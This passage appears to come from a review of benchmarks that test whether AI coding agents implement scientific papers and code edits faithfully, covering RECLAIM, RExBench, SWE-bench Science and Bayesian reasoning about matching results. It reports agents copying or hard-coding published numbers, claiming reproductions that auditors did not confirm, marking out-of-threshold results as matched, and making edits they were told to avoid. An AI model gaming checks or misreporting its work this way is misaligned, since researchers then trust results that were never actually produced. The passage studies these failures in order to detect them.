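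In another experiment, the models received the code without the paper. Their recall on the real cases fell by an average of 19.2 points, about half of what they had achieved with both the code and the paper. They could still find some discrepancies because readme files often summarise the paper and a model may have memorised the paper in training. Most of the leading models also did worst on the newest papers, which suggests that they benefit from having seen older ones. Recall is therefore likely to be lower on unpublished papers.

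Longer inputs also lowered recall. The models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step in the paper, somewhat worse at noticing that the two contradicted each other, and worst at noticing that the code had an important component the paper didn't mention. In the last case, they have no passage in the paper to check the code against, so they have to decide which of the code's many extra details matter scientifically.

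### Why a named requirement is easier to check

The requirement "the scale and shift are unconstrained" indicates what a model should check and roughly where. Given only the paper and the repository, the model has to come up with that check itself, along with hundreds of others, and then judge whether the result matters. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that models were far better at clarifying gaps in method descriptions than at locating them.

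The scores for the two tasks aren't on the same scale, however. A judge that marks requirements at random gets many of them right, but random guesses in an open-ended search find almost nothing. The difference between an F1 of 0.72 on PaperBench's code leaves and a recall of 46.7% on SciCoQA therefore doesn't measure how much harder the search is.

Grading with a rubric can also miss code that shouldn't be there, such as an extra sigmoid, because the rubric's requirements come from the paper and mostly list what the code should contain.

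*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that partly turns the open-ended search into specific checks. One agent lists claims from the paper, and another looks for each claim in the code. A second pair works in the opposite direction, starting from notable pieces of code and looking for them in the paper, which should help with components that the paper leaves out.

This division of work created many false alarms at first. An agent might read "normalise the features", assume L2 normalisation and report L1 code as a conflict. Liu and colleagues call this over-interpretation, and they addressed it by having the agent with the paper check the other agent's explanation and supply more exact wording. The agents that started from the code tended to report trivial details, such as environment setup, so Liu and colleagues added filters for relevance to the paper. The counts below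 are calculated from their percentages on SciCoQA's 92 real cases.

| System, using GPT-5.4 | Discrepancies found | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 | 58.7% | 5 |
| Several agents without the safeguards | 69 | 75.0% | 24 |
| Dude | 74 | 80.4% | 5 |

The comparison within this table is strong evidence for searching in both directions. The 58.7% for one model is harder to compare with the earlier 46.7%, because Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to match the reports to the known discrepancies. Dude's instructions also use the same six categories as SciCoQA to sort the paper's claims, which may help it on this dataset in particular. On 20 recent conference papers outside the dataset, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while one model reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. The total number of discrepancies in those papers is unknown, so Dude's recall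 on them can't be calculated.

### Judges that run code

A judge that can run a program can observe its behaviour instead of predicting it from the code. For example, it could run a loss function on a small batch to see whether the function returns the average or the sum. Several recent benchmarks give the judge tools for running code.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the judge is a Claude Code agent running Claude Opus 5. It works in a separate folder for each task and can read files, write code and run commands, but has no internet access. It normally has 90 minutes, or up to three and a half hours for tasks that require it to repeat more of the work. Each task starts a new session, so one submission can't influence the judge's verdict on the next.

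The judge in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) can also explore the submission's files and use tools. It receives a list of the correct steps from experts and, where available, reference code, so it has to infer less from the paper. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026), the judge traces each plotted value back to the saved data and the code that calculated it, then checks the calculation against the task's specification. This should expose a graph that looks correct but came from the wrong formula.

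A judge that can run code has better evidence than one that only reads it, but it still has to choose inputs that expose the mistake. Its marks therefore need to be compared with human marks too.

### Checking agent-written papers against their repositories

When an agent writes both the paper and the code, one can check whether the repository supports the paper's claims. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that does this. It extracts claims about the method, data, settings and results, then looks for the code behind each one. After this reading stage, it runs the relevant experiments and compares the output with the reported numbers. It is allowed to fix file paths and similar problems, but not to change the method.

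They tested it on work from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 repositories with agent-written reports. They excluded 92 that nobody could properly check, mostly because datasets or trained weights were missing. Three Claude models independently searched the remaining 96 for conflicts between the report and the code. Three of the researchers then checked every proposed issue and settled disagreements by discussion. They also inspected the repositories in which the models had found no conflicts.

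This procedure labeled 28 repositories as having at least one conflict and 68 as having none. The human checks make it unlikely that many of the 28 are mislabeled. But since Claude proposed the candidates, a subtle conflict that it missed would be labeled only if a person noticed it during the extra inspection. The true number of repositories with conflicts could therefore be higher, and ReAgent's recall could be lower than reported.

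The table shows how well three systems, all using GPT-5.4, identified the inconsistent repositories by reading them. The counts are derived from the accuracy, recall and F1 that Shen and colleagues report. Static-Audit is their adaptation of an earlier tool for finding flaws such as data leakage, and the last row is a simple baseline.

| System | Inconsistent repositories found | False alarms | Accuracy |
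|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | 31.3% |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 41.7% |
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 78.1% |
| Always answering "consistent" | 0 of 28 | 0 of 68 | 70.8% |

ReAgent was much better than the other two systems, and its 82% recall would make it useful for deciding which repositories a person should examine. Its accuracy is less impressive, because a checker that approved everything would score only seven points lower. Its precision was 59%, so about two in five of its warnings were false. The scoring is also lenient, because a system gets credit for flagging an inconsistent repository even if it points to the wrong line of code.

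The second stage, which runs the experiments, correctly judged whether execution supported the reported results in 90.6% of repositories. Both stages were right in 70.8%. In eight repositories, the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the code conflicted with the report, so checking only the results would have missed the conflict. ReAgent's reading stage flagged seven of the eight.

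## Do matching results show that the method was implemented faithfully?

Eight of the AutoSOTA repositories reproduced their reported numbers even though their code conflicted with the accompanying report. Faithful implementations also sometimes produce numbers that differ from the published ones. A match is still evidence of a faithful implementation, but it is weaker the more often unfaithful code would also match.

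### Faithful code that misses the number

The random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same program usually end with different scores. Training can also amplify tiny rounding differences between processors. The dataset may have changed since publication, for example if its maintainers removed faulty images.

Undisclosed tuning has a more systematic effect. Suppose a method's accuracy follows a bell curve around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a paper reports only the best score from 20 seeds. That score will average about 90.9%. If a checker accepts anything within 0.5 points of it, a single faithful run has about a one in five chance of matching. If the paper had reported the average of its runs, the chance would have been about two in three.

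*RECLAIM*, the benchmark of papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, gives a rough idea of how often a faithful implementation fails to match the published result. For each paper, the benchmark sets one result for the agent to reproduce, such as a test accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and a tolerance. A language model later read the transcripts of the 400 runs and sorted them into categories. It labelled 72 as reproduced and another 76 as faithful but outside the tolerance. If the 72 were also faithful, a faithful pipeline matched only about half the time. Twenty-four of the 76 misses were on papers whose code, data and trained weights were all available, so the agent had little to rebuild.

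Some of the 76 runs may contain a mistake that the language model overlooked. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so the researchers can't separate the agents' errors from the effects of seeds and hardware.

### Unfaithful code that hits the number

An unfaithful implementation can match the published result if the part it gets wrong has little effect on the score. The network with a sigmoid on its FiLM scale reached 95.9%, so a checker who accepted any score within two points of the original 97.4% would accept it.

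The choice of tolerance therefore matters. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark of astrophysics papers, the papers' authors supply tolerances meant to cover the variation between equally correct implementations. They are well placed to judge that variation, but they may not know how close a wrong implementation would come to the correct result. Paper authors and other experts also read the records of individual runs and rated how correct the implementation was and how much the agent relied on guesses or workarounds.

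An agent that knows the published number can also keep trying until its result matches. If wrong code produces a result within the tolerance 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one match. A checker who sees only the final output can't tell whether the agent matched the number on its first attempt or after several failures.

An agent can match a result even more easily by copying it. In nine *RECLAIM* runs, the agent repeated a number released with the original paper's code, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. To catch this, a language-model auditor traces each reported number to the run that produced it and gives a score of zero if the agent copied or hard-coded the number. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions (the 72 above and one with a different label).

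*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, a study of social-science papers, hid the published results from its agents. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them. The final version gave agents a description of the methods and empty copies of the results tables to fill in. This makes a match stronger evidence of a faithful implementation, although a model may still reproduce results from its training data.

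### How far a match should change a checker's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an implementation is faithful ($F$) after its results match ($M$):

$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(M \mid F)\,P(F) + P(M \mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}.$$

Suppose a checker starts with even odds. A faithful implementation would match with probability 0.7, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.35. After a match, the probability of faithfulness is

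$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

A third of the matching implementations are therefore still unfaithful. If the checker instead uses a result that unfaithful code matches with probability only 0.1, a match raises the probability that the code is faithful to 88%. Faithful code matches with probability 0.7 in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from unfaithful code matching less often.

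The table adds two other tolerances for the headline score. All the match probabilities are invented, and the checker always starts at 50%.

| Result | Match if faithful | Match if unfaithful | Belief after a match | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score, narrow tolerance | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% | 44% |
| Headline score, moderate tolerance | 0.70 | 0.35 | 67% | 32% |
| Headline score, wide tolerance | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
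| Result that mainly the true method produces | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% | 25% |

If the tolerance for matching the published result is wide, nearly every implementation matches, so a match is little evidence that the method was implemented faithfully. Narrowing the tolerance makes a match stronger evidence, but most faithful implementations then fail, so a miss is almost no evidence that an implementation is unfaithful.

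The probability that an implementation with matching results is faithful also depends on how often the agent's implementations are faithful overall. If one in five is, a match on the headline score at moderate tolerance raises the probability from 20% to only 33%, and a match on the more specific result raises it to 64%.

In the social-science study, a matching sign is weak evidence that the method was implemented faithfully. The best agent's coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Even if faithful code always got the sign right, one match would raise the probability that the code was faithful, rather than always guessing "positive", from 50% to only about 60%.

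The chance that unfaithful code produces matching results is usually unknown. A researcher could estimate it by deliberately breaking the code in different ways and counting how many broken versions still match, as with equivalence tests.

### Ablations, trends and intermediate quantities

An ablation, which removes one component of a method and measures what changes, can reveal an implementation error even when the headline score matches. Suppose a paper reports 90% accuracy with its new loss term and 86% without it. An agent's code computes the term but never adds it to the total loss, yet it reaches 89% because the agent tuned the rest of the training well. Removing the term from this code does not change its accuracy, whereas the paper reports a drop of four percentage points. Some of PaperBench's result requirements test for differences of this kind.

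Comparing results across several settings can reveal an error that a result at one setting does not. An example is the agent that divided by $\beta$ in the DPO loss instead of multiplying. In the correct version, a loss of about 0.127 requires $\beta h = 2$, where $h$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response, so $h$ falls from 20 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 4 at $\beta = 0.5$. In the faulty version, the same loss requires $h/\beta = 2$, so $h$ rises from 0.2 to 1. A plot of $h$ against $\beta$ would show the reversed trend even if one of the models happened to score well.

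Intermediate quantities are values a program computes while producing its final result. In the FiLM example, counting the negative scales in a single run would reveal the sigmoid, because the original model learned many negative scales and a sigmoid outputs only positive values.

Agents can make similar checks while they work. In the successful *RECLAIM* runs that required rebuilding a method, agents compared the rebuilt part with a quantity reported in the paper before spending computing time on it. The agents' most common error, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

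These results aren't always more informative than a headline score. Many trends, such as higher accuracy with more training data, appear with almost any method. Ablation results are also noisier, because they compare two noisy scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.7, so a single pair of runs can't reliably detect an effect of half a point. Each extra comparison also requires training another model. Matching the headline score on five datasets is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simpler method that matches it on one dataset will often match it on the others.

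### The Paper-replication study

In July 2026, Hans and Bilionis reported tests of Paper-replication, a workflow in which an agent breaks a paper into targets, each a result or claim to reproduce. They ran it three separate times on each of four scientific machine learning papers, using Codex with GPT-5.4 and no access to the authors' code. Over the 12 runs, the agent recorded 158 targets and marked all of them as matched.

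A target could count as matched only if the agent had recorded five things:

- the output itself, such as a number, table or figure;
- the run that produced it, including the command and whether it succeeded;
- its provenance, which links the output to the code, settings and random seed, and to the passages or equations that justify the method;
- a comparison with the paper under an acceptance rule;
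- the place where the result appears in the final report.

The type of acceptance rule depends on the claim. A numeric rule sets a tolerance, a distributional rule compares properties such as the mean or the number of peaks, and a structural rule looks for a pattern, such as which terms appear in an equation. A visual rule compares how two figures look. Programs outside the agent checked that the records existed and agreed with one another. They also compared digital fingerprints of the outputs with those of the paper's figures to catch direct copies.

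These requirements rule out several easy ways to obtain a match, and they produce records that a person can inspect. But the agent chose both the targets and the acceptance rules. It had to record each rule before judging the output and use any tolerance that the paper stated. Otherwise, it picked a convention and explained it. The programs could check that a rule existed, but not that it was strict enough or that the code correctly implemented the equation cited beside it.

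The choices varied between runs. The table shows the number of targets in each run and how many of a paper's claims the agent judged by the same type of rule in all three runs. The last column comes from a separate analysis in which Hans and Bilionis applied fixed thresholds to the numerical results.

| Paper | Purpose of the method | Targets per run | Same type of rule in every run | Inside the fixed threshold |
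|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT (2023) | Inferring physical quantities with their uncertainty | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 claims | No numerical result tested |
| PINN-I (2017) | Solving physical equations with neural networks | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 claims | 11 of 12 |
| PINN-II (2017) | Finding the coefficients of equations from data | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 claims | 23 of 24 |
| SINDy (2016) | Discovering equations from data | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 claims | 3 of 3 |

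The extra targets for PIFT arose because the agent listed the panels of a composite figure separately in one run. For the two PINN papers, the agent sometimes treated a claim as numeric and sometimes as structural, so a result that had to meet a tolerance in one run might only have had to show the right pattern in another.

Of the 39 numerical results, 37 fell within the fixed thresholds. The two misses were a solution to the Schrödinger equation, with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an error of 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched under its own rules, so a result marked "matched" could have an error nearly five times as large as the paper's own accuracy would suggest.

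The thresholds were also a matter of judgement. The PINN-II paper reports coefficient errors below 5% on clean data, but Hans and Bilionis allowed 10%. In three runs on the same coefficient of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the agent's errors were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three passed, but the first would have failed at 5%. These errors also show how much the same agent's results can vary between independent attempts at the same paper. From the overall variation, Hans and Bilionis estimate a probability of 0.73 to 0.90, depending on the paper, that another numerical result would fall within its threshold.

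The structural results are probably better evidence about the method. In every SINDy run, the agent recovered exactly the right terms in every equation. In every PIFT run, the data determined one physical coefficient precisely but left another uncertain, as the paper reports. The PINN-II coefficients are weaker evidence, because a different technique might also recover them from clean data.

The record of 158 out of 158 isn't comparable with a benchmark score. Each run had up to ten follow-up prompts that told the agent to continue until every target matched, which made a complete record more likely. A run could have ended with an unmatched target and an explanation, but none did. Hans and Bilionis also didn't test the same agent without the workflow, so the study can't show how much the workflow helped.

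The papers had also been public for three to ten years, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen them in training, perhaps along with code that implements them. Keeping the authors' code out of the workspace doesn't remove what the model has already learned. The study is good evidence that a current agent can regenerate the main results of well-known papers in 1.2 to 13 hours, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same for a new paper or that every line of its code follows the text.

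### A rerun of the authors' code as the yardstick

The number printed in a paper comes from hardware, software and data that a checker may not have. The checker can instead rerun the authors' code on the machines used for the agent's code and compare the two results. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy, but the authors' code now gives 77% and the agent's code gives 76.8%. The agent's result is 3.2 points below the printed number and 0.2 points below the rerun. Since both programs ran under the same conditions, the 0.2-point gap is a better measure of how much they differ.

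*AUTOREPRODUCE* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReproduceBench, a benchmark of 13 papers from different areas of machine learning. To get reference results, the researchers stripped the official code down to its core and reran every experiment on A100 GPUs. They note that these results may differ from the published figures because their settings may not be identical to the original ones.

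Their main measure of results is the performance gap, which they average over the papers. For a reference result $r$ and an agent's result $a$, the gap on one paper is

$$\frac{|r - a|}{\max(r, a)}.$$

If the reference has an error of 0.1 and the agent's code has an error of 0.3, the gap is $0.2/0.3$, or 67%. The formula also counts an improvement as a deviation, which makes sense for a test of faithfulness because unexpectedly good results can indicate a different method.

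The size of the gap depends on how a paper reports its results. If an agent gets 90% accuracy and the reference gets 95%, the gap is about 5%. Reported as error rates, the same results are 10% and 5%, and the gap is 50%. An average over papers with different metrics therefore gives some deviations far more weight than others.

Code that doesn't run gets a gap of 100%, so the average gap mixes crashes with wrong results. The last column below excludes the crashes from the average. The "paper-level" score is an LLM judge's rating of how well the code covers five key points from the paper.

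| System and model | Paper-level score | Code ran | Performance gap | Gap among code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, GPT-4o | 63.5 | 23.1% | 82.3% | 23% |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 90.4 | 17.9% | 89.2% | 40% |
| AutoReproduce, GPT-4o | 82.1 | 76.9% | 41.8% | 24% |
| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 90.9 | 92.3% | 24.3% | 18% |
| AutoReproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6 | 94.9% | 19.7% | 15% |

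AutoReproduce, Zhao and colleagues' own system, looks for missing details in cited papers and their code. With GPT-4o, its performance gap was half that of Agent Laboratory, an earlier system. But among programs that ran, the two systems had almost the same gap, so AutoReproduce's smaller overall gap came from getting more code to run. Agent Laboratory's few working programs may have been for easier papers, in which case comparing only programs that ran understates AutoReproduce's advantage. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current agents.

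PaperCoder and AutoReproduce had nearly identical paper-level scores with o3-mini, even though their results differed greatly. Zhao and colleagues found that paper-level judging overlooks fine details, while comparing the code only with the reference code penalises harmless differences. They therefore also gave the judge both the paper's key points and the reference code. The resulting "mixed-level" scores were 60.3 for PaperCoder and 75.2 for AutoReproduce. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for the paper-level scores. The difference is partly due to the human raters' instructions to treat the reference code as the absolute standard.

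The raters gave AutoReproduce with o3-mini an average of 7.4 out of 10 for the method. They found that the generated code often had the right overall architecture but differed from the reference in details such as the stride and padding of convolutions (how far a filter moves at each step and how much filler surrounds the image). Missing information about the learning-rate schedule also made it hard to reproduce the results precisely.

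Rerunning the authors' code gives a better reference result than the number reported in the paper only if the code matches the paper, because the rerun includes the effect of any undocumented step. A single rerun is also subject to chance, so the fairest comparison runs both the authors' code and the agent's code with several seeds.

### Tracing the source of a mismatch

A mismatch is more useful if the checker can trace its cause. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* describes a way to do this for 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the authors' code. Its agents worked from a methods summary that another language model had extracted from each paper, so a mismatch could come from the agent, the summary, the original paper or missing data.

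For each result that differed noticeably, a language model located the relevant lines in the authors' code and the agent's code and described how they differed. It then attributed the difference to the paper if the paper didn't describe the authors' code properly, to the summary if the paper was clear but the summary wasn't, or to the agent if the summary was correct but the agent didn't follow it. In one case, the paper didn't explain how the dataset recorded party membership. One agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly chose 200, so the same gap in the paper caused an error in only one of the two runs.

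The largest share of the differences was attributed to the papers, followed by the agents, but these shares are uncertain. When people checked 53 of the differences, they agreed that 49 were meaningful. They confirmed the assigned source for only 33 of those 49, were unsure about ten and rejected it for six. The shares also depended on which model assigned the source. On the same 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. Finding where two programs differ is apparently much easier than identifying the source of the difference, which requires judging what the paper's text allowed.

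## How is faithfulness measured when an agent changes an existing codebase?

Researchers often want an agent to change a method that already works, for example by adding a term to a loss or trying another model. The repository supplies the data loading, the interfaces between files and a default value for every setting, so the agent has less to write than when it rebuilds a paper. It also gets fewer warnings when something is wrong. In SciReplicate-Bench, where a model fills in one missing function, an empty function fails at once. But if an edit to a complete repository never takes effect, the original experiment still runs and prints its original, plausible results.

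The grader therefore has to check that the agent made the requested change, that the change reaches the experiment, and that nothing else moved.

### A penalty with a coefficient of zero

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to add a regularisation term, which discourages large weights, to a repository's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ should be 0.01. The repository already has an unused setting for it, with a default of 0. The agent writes a correct function for the sum of squared weights, multiplies the result by that setting and adds the product to the loss, but leaves the setting at 0. If the weights are 3, −1 and 2 and the task loss is 0.50, the sum of squares is 14 and the new loss should be 0.50 + 0.01 × 14 = 0.64. The code returns 0.50, so it trains the same model as before.

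A reviewer might read the diff, which lists the lines the agent added, removed or changed. The new function and sum both look right. The coefficient's default of 0 isn't in the diff because the agent didn't change it, so the reviewer finds the mistake only by tracing where the coefficient gets its value.

A unit test, which runs one small part of a program on known inputs, can also miss the error. A test of the penalty function gets 14 and passes. A test of the whole loss that supplies its own coefficient of 0.01 gets 0.64 and also passes. Only a test that loads the experiment's real settings gets 0.50 and fails.

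Comparing outputs with the change on and off catches the mistake most directly. With the same seed, the original and edited programs give identical losses, whereas a working penalty would have changed the first one. A difference wouldn't prove that the edit was right, though, because a coefficient of 0.1 would also change the loss, to 1.90, and so would an unrequested change to the data. Three comparisons distinguish these possibilities.

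| Comparison | If the edit is right | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original code and edited code with the coefficient forced to 0 | Identical losses | An unrequested change elsewhere |
| Edited code with the coefficient forced to 0 and edited code as submitted | Different losses | A change that never reaches the experiment |
| Edited code as submitted and a calculation by hand | Both give 0.64 | A wrong formula or coefficient |

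Some edits make the first comparison harder. For instance, initializing a new layer's weights uses random numbers, which can change every later random number even if the layer is switched off.

Final accuracy is a weaker check, because the original program may already score within the tolerance for a correct solution.

### How RExBench specifies and grades an extension

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) tests agents on 12 research extensions, each a new experiment that builds on a published paper and its code. The agent receives the paper, the repository and a written instruction, and returns its edits.

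One extension builds on WinoDict, a study of whether language models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The agent must replace the invented words with existing English words, whose usual meanings the model has to ignore. The instruction defines groups of common and rare words, requires the correct inflection (a past-tense verb needs a past-tense replacement), and specifies the model, the prompt template, and where to save the results. It also specifies that the rest of the repository should stay unchanged. The agent must work out which parts of the code to edit.

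For each task, an expert with at least a PhD student's experience confirmed that the repository reproduced the paper's results, then wrote a reference solution and recorded its numbers. At least one other researcher validated the solution. The team revised the instructions several times to remove ambiguity. Where two reasonable choices could give different results, they specified one, such as a particular library's correlation function. They acknowledge that a real request, such as a supervisor's suggestion to try something, would be much less clear.

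The experts' first step resembles the whole task in CORE-Bench, where the agent only reruns the authors' code. Because the agent doesn't change the method, CORE-Bench doesn't test faithfulness. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) classifies CORE-Bench's scoring as an answer check. The paper also describes AstaBench, a broad suite of scientific tasks, as using a different measure for each part, so AstaBench's overall score doesn't isolate the ability to edit research code.

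In RExBench, the evaluators apply the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the repository, inside a container with the required software and on the same type of hardware as the reference solution. They fix the random seeds where possible and allow 12 hours, about twice as long as the slowest reference solution needs. They then calculate three measures:

- Execution success means that the code ran without errors.
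- Final success means that the results matched those of the reference solution.
- File recall is the share of the files edited in the reference solution that the agent also edited.

If an experiment is fully deterministic, final success requires an exact match with the reference solution's result. For other experiments, Edwards and colleagues ran the reference solution five times with different seeds and accepted results within two standard deviations of the mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so if the results were normally distributed, about one faithful run in seven would fall outside this range. An edit that had no effect would also pass if the extension barely changed the original result. But Edwards and colleagues report that the ranges were very narrow and that they saw no correct implementation fail and no incorrect one pass.

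File recall, the share of expected files that an agent edits, is a poor guide to faithfulness, as two of the tasks show. On WinoDict, Claude 4 Sonnet edited a quarter of the expected files, yet three of its five attempts matched the reference. On a task that has a model read each question twice, it edited all the expected files and its code ran in four of five attempts, but none matched the reference.

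### The gap between running and matching

Edwards and colleagues ran every combination of model and scaffold five times on each task, for 60 runs per agent. OpenHands lets the model explore the repository and edit it over many steps. In their version of aider, the model sees a list of files, chooses which to change and writes all its edits in a single step. They tested six models in the original study and added Claude 4.5 Opus later. The table shows results without hints.

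| Model | OpenHands: ran | OpenHands: matched | aider: ran | aider: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 42% | 47% | 23% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 33% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 27% | 42% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 27% | 23% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 8% | 20% | 3% |
| o1 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet produced code that ran in 41 of 60 attempts, but only 20 of those programs matched the reference solution. The other 21 gave the wrong result, slightly more than the 19 that failed to run. For GPT-5, 21 of the 37 programs that ran were wrong. Someone who accepted every program that ran without errors would therefore have accepted a wrong result about half the time from either agent.

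The figures for Claude 4.5 Opus are inconsistent on one task, where three attempts count as matching but none counts as having run. On the other 11 tasks, 42 attempts ran and 20 gave the wrong result, so the gap between running and matching was still large for this late-2025 model.

With only 12 tasks, differences of a few points between models mean little. The scaffolds also prevented the models from running Python code, so they couldn't test their edits. An agent that can run the program would fix many of the crashes. It could also compare the experiment's results with and without the change, though it might not do so.

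Edwards and colleagues conclude that silent errors become more common as models improve. They count 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet, both with OpenHands, but the rates in the table imply 11 and 21. The much weaker o1 also had 20. The results better support the narrower claim that silent errors make up more of the remaining failures as crashes become rarer. They account for a third of o1's failures with OpenHands and just over half of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Code that runs is also more often right with Claude 4 Sonnet than with o1, whose 20 running programs were all wrong.

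### What the silent errors were

Edwards and colleagues read the edits that caused silent errors in the work of the original study's two best agents, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenHands with GPT-5. Logic mistakes outnumbered wrong values, such as an incorrect hyperparameter or file path, by about two to one. The team judged that 16 errors needed only a small local fix, four needed a local change to the logic, and four needed broader revision. The errors were often harder to find than to fix, even for the experts who had written the reference solutions.

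Some edits had no effect, like the penalty with a coefficient of zero. One extension required the agent to alter sentences in ways that no human language does. Both agents misused a library for handling grammatical trees, but their code caught any error and returned the original paper's tree, so the script continued without the new version. In another task, GPT-5 misread the output of a library that measures how complicated a program is. Its code fell back on a default of 0, and the final results were identical to those of the original experiment.

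Error handling of this kind is good practice in a web service that has to stay up, but in an experiment it removes the only sign the agent would have had that something was wrong. Comparing the results with the original ones would have revealed the default of 0 immediately.

Other failures came from unrequested changes, which the agents made despite being told to leave the rest of the repository alone. In the task about reading questions twice, Claude 4 Sonnet changed a configuration file field that fed into the model's input in one experiment. In another task, GPT-5 changed an output path, so the evaluation scripts couldn't find the results and the attempt failed whether or not its method was right.

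### The effect of hints

Edwards and colleagues also gave the agents two levels of hints. The first helped them find information, for example by naming the function to edit. The second added step-by-step instructions for the implementation. The table shows how often the OpenHands agents' results matched.

| Model | No hints | Location hints | Location hints and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
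| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |

Location hints made Claude 4 Sonnet's code more accurate, increasing the number of attempts that matched from 20 to 26, but the code ran in 41 attempts with or without them. Adding the steps led to six more attempts running but no more matching. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding where to make the change, which an agent doesn't have to do when it writes a repository from scratch.

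More detailed hints sometimes made results worse. On a task involving a network trained on the board game Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all five attempts both without hints and with location hints, but in none when given the steps. The steps included using an existing helper function, which the model used incorrectly. It had earlier written the same logic correctly itself. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the same steps and succeeded every time.

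### Testing that nothing else broke

RExBench's final result can reveal an unrequested change only if the change affects the numbers. Software benchmarks usually test separately for damage from such changes. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 119 tasks from 98 scientific repositories, in fields such as chemistry and materials science. The agent gets a description of the problem and some public tests. After it submits its changes, the evaluators run private tests.

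The private tests fall into two groups, depending on whether they passed before the agent's changes. Fail2Pass is the share of previously failing tests that now pass, which measures whether the requested change works. Pass2Pass is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, which measures whether the rest of the software still works.

For the penalty, a Fail2Pass test could require a loss of 0.64 under the experiment's real settings. The original code and the agent's code both return 0.50, so both fail. A Pass2Pass test could require the data loader to return the same first batch as before. This test would fail if the agent had also changed the order of the examples.

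A high Pass2Pass score is only as informative as the tests behind it. If a task has no private tests that passed before the agent's change, Xu and colleagues set the score to 1, although nothing has been checked. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, solved fewer than half of the tasks on the first attempt. The failures Xu and colleagues analysed include repairs that treated only the visible symptom or covered only part of the system. These tasks involve fixing or extending scientific software rather than implementing a paper, so the scores aren't directly comparable with RExBench's.

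A change can also pass the existing tests even though a person would reject it. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet issues from software repositories, and the model's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR also had people check whether each change could be merged as it stood, and concluded that scoring by tests alone overestimates what the agent can do. Some of the reviewers' criteria, such as documentation and formatting, concern quality rather than faithfulness, so this is only indirect evidence that tests can miss a wrong method.

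### Requirements that the request doesn't repeat

During a research project, a request to change code may be one sentence long, while the paper, the earlier discussion and the existing files determine what counts as correct. Lin and colleagues built ARE-bench from 75 requests that researchers made in their own sessions with agents. For each task, they restore the workspace to its state just before the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts, and give the agent a summary of the earlier decisions that still apply. The tasks range from literature surveys to writing, and 32 of them include requirements about code.

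A language model, GLM-5.3, grades the result as pass or fail on each item of a hidden checklist, which has about 16 items on average. The items don't require a particular implementation, so an unusual but valid edit can pass. The main score is the share of tasks on which every item passes. GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest at 66.2%, although it passed an average of 92.7% of the items per task. When only code requirements are counted, it passed every item in 85.4% of the relevant tasks, and the weakest of the seven models did so in 59.4%.

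Lin and colleagues then regraded the same work, starting with the checklist items that came from the request itself or from general professional standards. They then added the items that came from earlier decisions or from materials in the workspace, such as the method in a reference paper.

| Model | Request and general standards | With earlier decisions and workspace materials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
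| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

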